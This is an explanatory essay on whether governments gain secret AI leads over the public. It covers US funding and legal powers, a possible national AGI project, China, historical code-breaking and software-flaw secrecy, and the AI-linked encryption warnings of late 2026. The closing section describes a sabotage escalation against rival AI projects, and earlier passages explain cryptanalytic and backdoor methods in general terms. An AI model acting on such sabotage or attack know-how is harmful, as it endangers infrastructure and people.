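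About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. The department received more than 5,000 proposals, so about 6% succeeded.

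Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and the Senate's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting it. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. If those reports were right, chosen teams would be gaining partly at the expense of other scientists.

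The department's computers are huge by scientific standards but not by those of AI companies. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has about 38,000 graphics chips. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 chips of a newer type. The AI company xAI already had 100,000 chips in a single data centre in 2024. On this evidence, the American government is unlikely to overtake the leading companies with its own machines, and it also depends on those companies for models.

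Genesis could narrow the gap between government and public as easily as widen it. Universities and companies take part, and MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets the right to use them. Gil wants to open the combined computing resources to scientists across the country. Any government lead is likely to be largest in secret work, such as nuclear weapons research, and where the laboratories get new tools early. For example, Oak Ridge used an early-access programme to connect Frontier to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves computer code.

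### Powers to compel and classify

Companies have mostly worked with the government by agreement. American law gives officials stronger powers, though Congress did not create them with AI in mind.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them first. The government could use it to get chips or computing power ahead of other customers, which would create a quantity gap. It is much less clear that the Act could force a company to retrain a model without its safeguards, since that means making a new product rather than selling an existing one sooner. Pentagon officials reportedly threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026 but labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead. President Biden had used the Act more mildly in 2023, to make companies report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that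 executive order in January 2025.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency decides that publishing the application would harm national security. An order lasts for a year, and the government can renew it. Around 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. Such an order could stop a university from publishing a new way to train AI while the government used it. It would have little effect on a large AI company that keeps its methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

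The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest in letting the government keep private work secret. Ordinary classification covers only information the government owns or controls. But under the Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without seeing any government document. A similar law for AI would let the government keep a company's discovery secret before anyone outside the company knew of it. The courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

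No AI law of this kind exists, and companies have kept some discoveries quiet by choice. The labs that found the weaknesses in encryption in late 2026 apparently told the government without being ordered to. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility of hackers stealing new code-breaking methods from AI labs. Such a theft would give officials a strong argument for taking control of this work.

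Officials may not need to use these powers openly. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* is an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. It describes a scenario in which a few officials visit each leading lab and politely ask to follow its progress, with legal action as an unspoken threat. Its account of the law is weak because it relies on chatbot summaries, but its guess about how officials would exert influence has held up better. In the summer of 2026, companies let officials influence their customer lists under an officially voluntary programme.

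### A single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a national AI project in *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024. He expected the American government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which the leading labs would probably join through contracts or a joint venture rather than formal nationalisation. He argued that private companies could not protect their work from Chinese spies, and that decisions about AI far beyond human ability needed a proper chain of command.

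The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the government to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and the highest priority rating for the supplies they needed.

Congress has not set up such a project, and policy has mostly moved in the opposite direction. Genesis divides its money among hundreds of teams. The Pentagon wants several suppliers, and Michael told Vincent that relying on one company's model had been a mistake. But Aschenbrenner's dates have not passed, and the closer ties of 2026, such as classified testing and company engineers inside the NSA, fit the loose partnership he had in mind.

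A single project could give the government a long lead. If the government merged five companies with equal amounts of computing power, the new project would have five times as much as each had alone. If computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, as Epoch AI found, one company would need about 20 months to grow that much. The merger would also remove the competitors that now sell their best models to the public, leaving the public with foreign models, open weights and whatever the government chose to release. Open-weight developers could fall further behind, because some of them train their models on the leading models' answers.

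This calculation is crude because five times the computing power does not guarantee a better model. Researchers might resign rather than work for the government, and five teams trying different ideas may learn more than one large team. The merger could take a year or more. It might also be illegal without an act of Congress. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the steel mills without Congress's approval.

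Supporters of a single project argue that it would be safer because having fewer developers lowers the chance that one of them will be reckless or malicious. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* adds that governments are usually more patient than companies, and that the United States and China might work together to limit the spread of AGI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argued that a project with a comfortable lead could use some of it for safety research instead of racing. One project would also have fewer buildings, staff and copies of the model to guard.

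Keeping everything in one place makes security easier to organise but a single theft much more damaging. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. The online essay concedes that government control could make the race with China more hostile and concentrate power in dangerous hands, and it does not decide whether the benefits outweigh these risks. Forethought advises against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

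The disagreement is partly about whether an accident or theft at one of several labs is more likely than an abuse of power by the people who run the only one. But some benefits of having fewer developers don't require a large capability gap. A single project could still release its models within weeks, as companies do now. It would need to keep the public far behind only if its purpose was to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

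### When AI speeds up AI research

A government that controls an AI company or has early access to its models shares the company's internal lead over the public. If AI speeds up AI research, that lead grows even if the delay before each model's release stays the same.

The table shows the effect of a three-month delay. Its last column uses the UK institute's estimate that the length of cyber tasks a model can handle is doubling every 4.7 months.

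| Pace of AI progress | What a three-month delay is worth at the present pace | Length of task the internal model can handle, compared with the public one |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 3 months | 1.6 times |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 2.4 times |
| Four times as fast | 12 months | 5.9 times |
| Ten times as fast | 30 months | about 80 times |

In every row, the public gets the model three months late. The delay could also grow, because a company's researchers would use the internal model while outside researchers had only the released one, so the company would improve its AI faster. Forethought expects the leading project to gain a huge advantage over its rivals once AI surpasses human experts at AI research. Rivals could limit this advantage if they had enough computing power and reached the same point soon afterwards.

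The evidence from 2026 is mixed. A scientist at Oak Ridge said AlphaEvolve shortened some work on improving supercomputer code from months or even years to days (MeriTalk, *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*). People still had to define the goals carefully and check the results. The newest models also exceeded the UK institute's trend for cyber tasks.

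However, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress, and Epoch AI's general capabilities index has also grown fairly steadily since 2024. Both findings are consistent with the Oak Ridge result if AI speeds up particular tasks while slower steps, such as large training experiments, still limit the overall pace.

Progress may have sped up even if its pace has not doubled. If it were 50% faster, a three-month delay would cover as much progress as four and a half months did at the old pace, which is a modest change. Anthropic was also assessing only itself, and its finding could soon be out of date. If progress became ten times faster than it is now, even the 30 days of early access in Trump's June order would cover about ten months of progress at today's pace.

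### China

China's government needs special contracts or mergers less to get what it wants from an AI company. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the Communist Party has branches inside many private firms. Since 2023, companies have had to keep politically forbidden content out of the AI services they offer to the public. Officials have no obvious need for the same filters, so the rules create a safeguards gap between the state and the public.

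Open-weight models reduce that gap, and Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so for now the Chinese public may have models nearly as good as the state's. The state's larger advantages are its data, its cameras and its power over the companies, as with the facial-recognition systems its police bought from commercial firms.

In late August 2026 China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law for the first time since 2010. The law covers the use of civilian resources and personnel. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* links the revision to fears about how China might mobilise civilians for cyber conflict, but it is an opinion article and does not show what the law would require of an AI lab. It also describes an American programme, announced 16 days before the revision, that lets approved private companies spy on and disrupt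 foreign networks under federal oversight, so the line between state and company is becoming less clear in the United States too.

No Chinese government model that surpasses the companies' best is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. Purchasing records show what many Chinese police forces buy. But the military's AI contracts are secret, and outsiders have little hope of obtaining them through a lawsuit, the way The Intercept obtained US military AI contracts.

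## What earlier government leads in code-breaking and software flaws show

Outsiders can't yet judge what governments do with secret AI, but they can study two older fields in which governments were ahead. In cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, intelligence agencies knew mathematics that universities had not yet discovered. The same agencies also collected software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Academics ended some of these leads by making the same discoveries, and a leak ended another.

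### The secret in the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s American banks and companies had no standard encryption method they could trust. The government's standards bureau asked for proposals, IBM submitted one, and the NSA advised on it. The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became official in 1977. Academics were suspicious of it for two reasons. The key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, was only 56 bits long. IBM and the NSA also would not explain how they had chosen the S-boxes, the tables that do much of the scrambling. Critics wondered whether the NSA had built in a secret way to break the encryption.

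The explanation began to emerge in 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets the target system to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. With an ideal cipher those differences would look random, but with a real one some appear too often. The attacker guesses a few bits of the key, uses the guess to undo the last stage of encryption, and checks whether the expected difference appears as often as it should. A wrong guess gives a random-looking result. This lets the attacker find the key in pieces instead of trying all 72 quadrillion possible keys.

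Biham and Shamir could break a version of DES with eight rounds of scrambling in minutes on a personal computer. The real version has 16 rounds, and breaking it required about 140 trillion chosen messages, which made the attack impractical. Small changes to the S-boxes would have made DES much weaker, so its designers had probably known about the attack. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, confirmed this in 1994. His team had the technique by 1974, and after talking to the NSA they kept it secret. Explaining the S-boxes would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

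The government's side therefore led the public by about 16 years. The public benefited in one respect, because it got a cipher that resisted an attack it didn't know about. But designers who didn't know the secret kept building weak ciphers. The Japanese company NTT published one called FEAL in 1987, and differential cryptanalysis broke it easily.

The short key was a real weakness. According to the NSA's own declassified history, the agency wanted 48 bits and settled for 56. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, and the NSA could do more of that work than almost anyone else. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA had helped protect the public from an attack that anyone who knew of it could have used, but it had also favoured a key short enough for a rich agency to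 search.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, perhaps by courier. Public-key cryptography removes this step. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it.

James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that it should be possible for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. It relies on multiplying two large prime numbers, which is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, soon found a related way for two strangers to agree on a key. GCHQ kept all of this secret and made little use of it.

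Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA. None of them knew of the British work, which GCHQ revealed only in December 1997. GCHQ's practical lead lasted about four years, a quarter as long as the lead in differential cryptanalysis. Neither agency could have known how long its secret would last, because that depended on a few academics whose interests it didn't control.

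American officials tried to slow academic research on cryptography. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests. The NSA then sought a standing committee to review academic cryptography papers before publication, according to int08h's blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). Researchers accepted only voluntary review, and open research kept growing.

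### The Clipper chip and export controls

By the 1990s the public had strong encryption, and the American government tried other ways to keep its access to people's messages. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret algorithm that the NSA had designed. Each chip had its own key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key, and police with legal authority could get both halves and listen to the calls.

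Buyers had little reason to want the Clipper chip, because free software offered encryption without a government key and foreign customers were unlikely to pay for a product the US government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could also bypass the police access. The chip transmitted the information police needed for decryption in a field protected by a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A computer could try random fields until one passed the check, and the user would then have the NSA's strong encryption without the police being able to unlock it. The government gave up on the chip within a few years.

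Export controls lasted longer. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and software companies could generally sell abroad only products with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days, using computers at his university and research institute. American authorities investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread overseas. The rules made so little sense that, as int08h recounts, the programmer Phil Karn could export a printed book of encryption code but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk.

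The US government relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, so the controls cost American firms sales without keeping the technology from anyone who wanted it. A federal appeals court panel had also ruled in 1999 that source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

Parity gave the public encryption strong enough for online banking, shopping and private messages. Thieves can exploit weakened encryption just as police can, and the export rules continued to cause harm after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites, including the NSA's public site, could still be tricked into using the weak keys of the export era.

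Police warned throughout the 1990s that they would lose evidence. They did lose some, though good figures are scarce. American courts reported 3,576 authorised wiretaps for 2013. Police encountered encryption in 41 of them and could not read the messages in nine. The largest messaging apps have since begun encrypting everything by default, so the loss has probably grown. The FBI later claimed that it could not open 7,775 phones in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many more than once. The real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, which is still a lot of investigations.

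Intelligence agencies have disclosed less about their losses, but their spending suggests they took those losses seriously. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme that spent about $250 million a year making commercial products easier to spy on. Cryptographers had long suspected that the NSA had put a back door into Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers. The standards institute withdrew the method in 2014. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Somebody had replaced a number that Dual_EC_DRBG used with their own, which let them read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

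### EternalBlue

The NSA used a tool called EternalBlue for more than five years, according to the *Washington Post*. It exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers, and it let an attacker take over a machine without its owner clicking on anything. Former officials told the newspaper that the tool produced extraordinary intelligence, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft.

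In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April, and on 12 May the WannaCry attack used it to spread software that locked people's files and demanded payment. Europol, the European police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June an attack called NotPetya, which they blamed on the Russian military, also used EternalBlue and did even more damage.

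Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before WannaCry struck, so the people who ran unpatched computers share the blame. They might have had five years to install it, instead of two months, if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw at the start. But the agency would then have lost five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders can't assess.

The theft gave criminals a finished weapon, so they didn't have to discover the flaw or even understand it well. The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first to obtain the agency's methods. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some other NSA tools from March 2016, perhaps after catching them in an attack on its own networks.

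### How the US government decides what to keep

The vulnerabilities equities process is the American government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. It dates from about 2010, but few people had heard of it until 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a bug that exposed passwords and keys on a large share of the internet's servers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, accused the NSA of having known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The NSA denied it. The White House outlined the process soon afterwards and published its full charter in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware attack.

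Under the charter, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, their experts have about a week to settle the matter. If they can't, it goes to a review board, which votes if it can't reach a consensus. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reviews the decision every year.

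Ten departments and agencies, all in the executive branch, sit on the board. The Defense Department (which includes the NSA), the CIA, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have obvious reasons to want secrets. The departments of Commerce, Treasury, Energy, State and Homeland Security and the White House budget office have more reason to worry about the people who use the software, though several also do intelligence or police work.

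The board considers how many people use the software, how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, how much harm would follow and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with allies. The charter doesn't specify how much each factor should count, so two boards could reach opposite decisions on the same facts and both comply with it.

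The government reports little about the results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but did not say how long it had used them first. Congress later required an annual report with a short unclassified part. The first figures to become public, for 2023, listed 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which the government had kept secret after an earlier review. They did not include the number still secret, so readers cannot tell whether 39 is most of the total or a small part of it.

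Some flaws never reach the board because the charter lets agencies respect agreements with foreign partners and with companies that sell them hacking tools. Soghoian argues that the process is biased towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption, which can matter more than any single bug.

### How often others find the same flaw

The case for keeping a software flaw secret depends on how often others rediscover such flaws. If nobody else will ever find a flaw that the NSA has discovered, disclosing it protects the public only from the NSA itself and from anyone who steals the secret. But if a foreign agency or a criminal is likely to find it next month, keeping it secret leaves people exposed to them too. Two groups of researchers published very different estimates of the rediscovery rate in 2017.

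In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied about 200 secret software flaws that a private group of hackers had collected between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that outsiders had found and published about 5.7% of such a collection after one year. The typical flaw stayed usable for almost seven years. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 recorded flaws in browsers, Android and other widely used software. They estimated that 15 to 20% were reported again by someone else within a year.

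The table shows the chance that somebody else has found a flaw after different periods, if the yearly rate of discovery stays constant. The last column uses an invented rate for a world in which many people use AI to search for flaws.

| Years kept secret | 5.7% a year (RAND) | 15% a year (Herr and colleagues) | 20% a year (Herr and colleagues) | 50% a year (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 15% | 20% | 50% |
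| 3 | 16% | 39% | 49% | 88% |
| 5 | 25% | 56% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 44% | 80% | 89% | over 99% |

At RAND's rate, an agency that keeps a flaw secret for five years has a three-in-four chance of still being the only one that knows about it, but at the higher rates somebody else has probably found it by then.

The estimates differ partly because they use different data. RAND could count a rediscovery only when somebody made it public, so it missed any rival agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet, and its figure is likely too low. Herr and his co-authors used data from programmes that pay people to report bugs, where many searchers use similar tools on the same products. An intelligence agency's best flaws are probably more obscure, so the Herr team's figure may be too high for them. The true rediscovery rate for flaws that governments keep could lie anywhere between the two figures,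 and it surely varies by type of software.

AI is likely to raise the rate at which different groups find the same flaw, because more groups will be able to search. If ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw in a year, the chance that at least one finds it is 40%. Groups that use similar models will also tend to look in the same places, so they are more likely to find the same flaws. A company can delay this by restricting a model that is good at hacking, but open-weight models have been only about four to eight months behind the leading models.

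Even a rediscovery rate of zero would not have prevented WannaCry, because the attackers used a stolen tool. An agency has to consider the chance of theft as well as the chance of rediscovery, and the Shadow Brokers had already shown the risk of theft when the charter was written.

### The warnings of December 2026

In late November 2026 rumours spread that AI companies had found ways to break encryption. On 30 November The Information reported, in a passage that int08h quotes, that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Two days later the NSA issued its warning about encryption already in use.

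The agency called the companies' discoveries a significant threat when combined with the danger from quantum computers, experimental machines that, if large enough, could break much of today's encryption. It recommended stronger encryption, called post-quantum cryptography, that is designed to withstand such machines. In a much calmer joint statement for a general audience, it and two other agencies denied any immediate and widespread threat. Neither statement named the affected methods.

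An attack that works but is very expensive would explain both. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggests that the threat could be immediate without being widespread, because few organisations can afford the attack. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, likewise plan on the assumption that a well-resourced state could now break at least one widely used system. The expense is fairly reassuring for a bank customer, but much less so for a dissident whose messages a rich government wants to read.

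#### Anthropic's published results

The separate findings that Anthropic published on 30 November concern lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards, so they are about the new encryption, not the older methods that the NSA wants replaced. The internet company Cloudflare had been briefed on the undisclosed discoveries, and its head, Matthew Prince, confirmed that they were unrelated to the published findings, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*.

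The main lattice result is a method that would, in theory, solve some lattice problems faster on a quantum computer. It beats existing methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses, and is much slower at real key sizes. Anthropic showed drafts to the government and outside cryptographers, then published the papers with their proofs. More than 20 cryptographers formed a review group, which found no practical danger and advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the group and a critic, Elliot Glazer, who thought weeks of secrecy over a harmless result had caused needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wishes people had waited patiently for the disclosure.

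#### What outsiders worked out

Nobody has published the other discoveries, but outsiders had a plausible guess about their subject within a day. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed that the NSA's list of methods to replace included the 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of public-key methods that protects much of the web, but not RSA. He concluded that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. The next day Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, the most common official curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which may mean only that an attack takes less work than it should.

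The inference could be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't state that anyone has weakened the listed methods, and that the government had never approved any of them for its most sensitive networks under its current rules. Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, noted that the NSA dropped P-256 a decade ago, so its absence from a list of approved methods proves little. But Mozilla has heard of a substantial advance against at least one widely used system, and Google plans for its Chrome browser to stop trusting certain P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, the kind of change companies rarely make because of a rumour.

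#### The cost of not explaining

Cloudflare received a briefing and Mozilla did not, though it also has to protect a great many people. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep them secret. On 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, published a short statement that named no algorithm. NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, apparently with Anthropic's published work in mind, and promised an earlier date for retiring its old standards.

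The silence made it harder to follow the official advice. Prince first told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, but the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where newer methods aren't ready. Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026) records that Prince then backed down and told people to follow the NSA. A hospital with money to replace only some of its systems that week would have chosen differently depending on whether it believed Prince's first advice or the NSA's. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove who owns a coin, fell by up to 14% on 3 December, according to Infobae's *CEO de Cloudflare advierte que la inteligencia artificial, y no la computación* (2026).

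There is a good argument for holding back the method itself, because replacing encryption across the internet takes months or years, and a published attack would be available to everyone in the meantime. Prince told Fortune that results of this kind would be too sensitive to publish at once. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports that he also said the researchers had given industry time to act before the techniques become public. The secrecy may therefore be temporary, but nobody has announced a date.

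That argument is a much weaker reason to hide the names of the affected methods. Once Valsorda had published his reading of the list, any foreign intelligence service could follow the same clues. Most would have worked out the names without him, while ordinary companies still had to guess. Officials may have feared that even the name of a method would show attackers where to look, as IBM and the NSA had feared about the S-boxes, but their own advice revealed much of that information.

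Some of the repair was already under way. Mozilla reports that 52% of Firefox's secure connections use post-quantum encryption, and Cloudflare moved its deadline for a full change from 2029 to 2027. The government is further behind. An executive order from June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. New encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored under the old encryption, and anyone who later gets the method could read them.

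#### Whether the NSA already knew

In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the companies found something the NSA had known for more than a decade. In 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list and required a higher security level for elliptic curves than for RSA. It also advised suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend money on the switch. Its stated reason was quantum computers, which threaten both methods.

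This is speculation, and there are more ordinary explanations. The agency had allowed P-256 for secret information and required a larger curve for top secret, so a single list covering both levels would naturally keep the larger one. RSA may have stayed because so much old equipment used it. Soghoian leaves the question open and notes that only people with access to classified information can answer it. If Wang is right, the NSA protected its own systems and let the public keep using the weaker method, the reverse of what it did with DES. In that case, an earlier and slower change to new encryption would have been possible, and much cheaper.

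thezvi reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic made unpublished advances. If these turn out to be the same discovery, two companies found it at nearly the same time, and a third, perhaps in China, may not be far behind.

### Where the comparison fails

Clifford Cocks found his public-key encryption method without a laboratory, as did the three academics who later rediscovered it. A frontier model requires a data centre, a large staff and a great deal of money, so a professor with a good idea can't reproduce one. A government's lead in models could therefore last longer than GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography, especially if the government controlled most of the chips. Today, competition between companies and countries that can afford to build models ends such leads, and a single national project would remove part of that competition.

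Stealing a model also differs from stealing a software exploit. Thieves could copy a model's weights as completely as the Shadow Brokers copied EternalBlue, but they would still need many chips to use the model on a large scale. Microsoft's Windows patch made EternalBlue useless against every updated computer, but no patch makes a stolen model useless, which is one difficulty with applying a vulnerabilities equities process to AI models.

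Encryption is also an unusually favourable case for parity, because strong encryption protects citizens without making them better at attacking anyone else. A strong AI model may help them both defend themselves and attack others, so the failure of Clipper and the export controls doesn't show that every restriction on AI would be futile or harmful.

The historical record is also incomplete, because it contains only the leads that became public. Soghoian points out that the last American code-breaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, although the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. Some of the NSA's leads may have lasted for decades and produced valuable intelligence without visible harm, while others may have done harm that nobody has traced to them.

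The older cases are a better guide to AI's discoveries than to AI itself. A new attack on a cipher is mathematics whether a person or an AI finds it, and another company's model can find it too. An agency that keeps such a discovery secret will probably be the only one to know of it for months, whereas IBM and the NSA kept theirs to themselves for 16 years.

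## When a government lead is justified, and for how long

Keeping a secret for only a few months can be worthwhile if somebody uses the time well. A software company that hears of a flaw two months before attackers do can fix it, and most of its customers may install the fix. Many people who defend a government lead in AI make a similar argument, though some want a lead that lasts for years. Their arguments differ in how long a lead they justify, and in whether the government has to be ahead of its own citizens or only of foreign rivals.

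### Technologies that favour the attacker

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one. Making a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, so only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

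He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve problems they share, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so would harm them greatly. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

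Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. Suppose 100 million people could use a model that made mass killing easy. At a rate of one in a million, about 100 of them would be willing to try. If only 10,000 people could use it, there would be about a 1% chance that even one of them would be willing.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose letting AI technology spread widely if it mainly helps defenders, and restricting it if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put biology in the restricted group because a virus copies itself and can spread long before anyone develops a treatment. They also include attacks on power and water systems, which may run unpatched software for years or even decades because operators often can't stop the machinery to update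 it, or because the company that wrote the software has closed. Browsers such as Chrome update often and are much easier to defend, so the same hacking skill could help defenders more than attackers when the target is a browser, but help attackers more when it is a waterworks.

The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* goes further, arguing that a single cheap weapon with no good defence would defeat any plan to protect people by giving everyone strong AI. For example, an attacker could release two pandemics at once when defenders had prepared for one. The essay concludes that a central authority, probably the United States and China acting together, would have to control the most powerful AI and keep others from building it.

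The best reply is that these dangers are a reason to keep certain abilities away from nearly everyone, including most officials. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. Hendrycks and his co-authors would give restricted biology tools to researchers who pass identity checks and have a legitimate need. A university virologist could then use the same tools as an army virologist. Giving the tools only to the government would not remove the danger. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though he died before he could stand trial.

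Restrictions also become less effective over time. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because other people can rediscover what the censor hides. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect restrictions to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. So the argument justifies a restriction while people are using that time to build defences, and much less clearly after that.

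Bostrom's own lasting remedy would intrude on citizens far more than any restriction on AI models. He thinks states might need to watch everyone all the time to stop individuals from using a black-ball technology. In his illustration, people wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and does not try to settle whether the benefits outweigh that danger.

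### Foreign rivals

Many supporters of a government lead argue that other countries won't hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors agree that a voluntary halt would probably fail, because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger the halt, and nobody can yet verify compliance with a treaty. They also think that a country with sole possession of AI far beyond human ability might overwhelm the others as completely as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. If they are right, it seems to follow that one's own government should build such AI first.

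Hendrycks and his co-authors reject this conclusion because rivals would not wait to be overtaken. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any country that tries to gain a monopoly on advanced AI can expect others to sabotage the project. The others would begin by spying, then secretly damage the model's training, then openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort they might bomb the data centre. Satellites could see a desert compound full of chips, so a country could not keep one secret.

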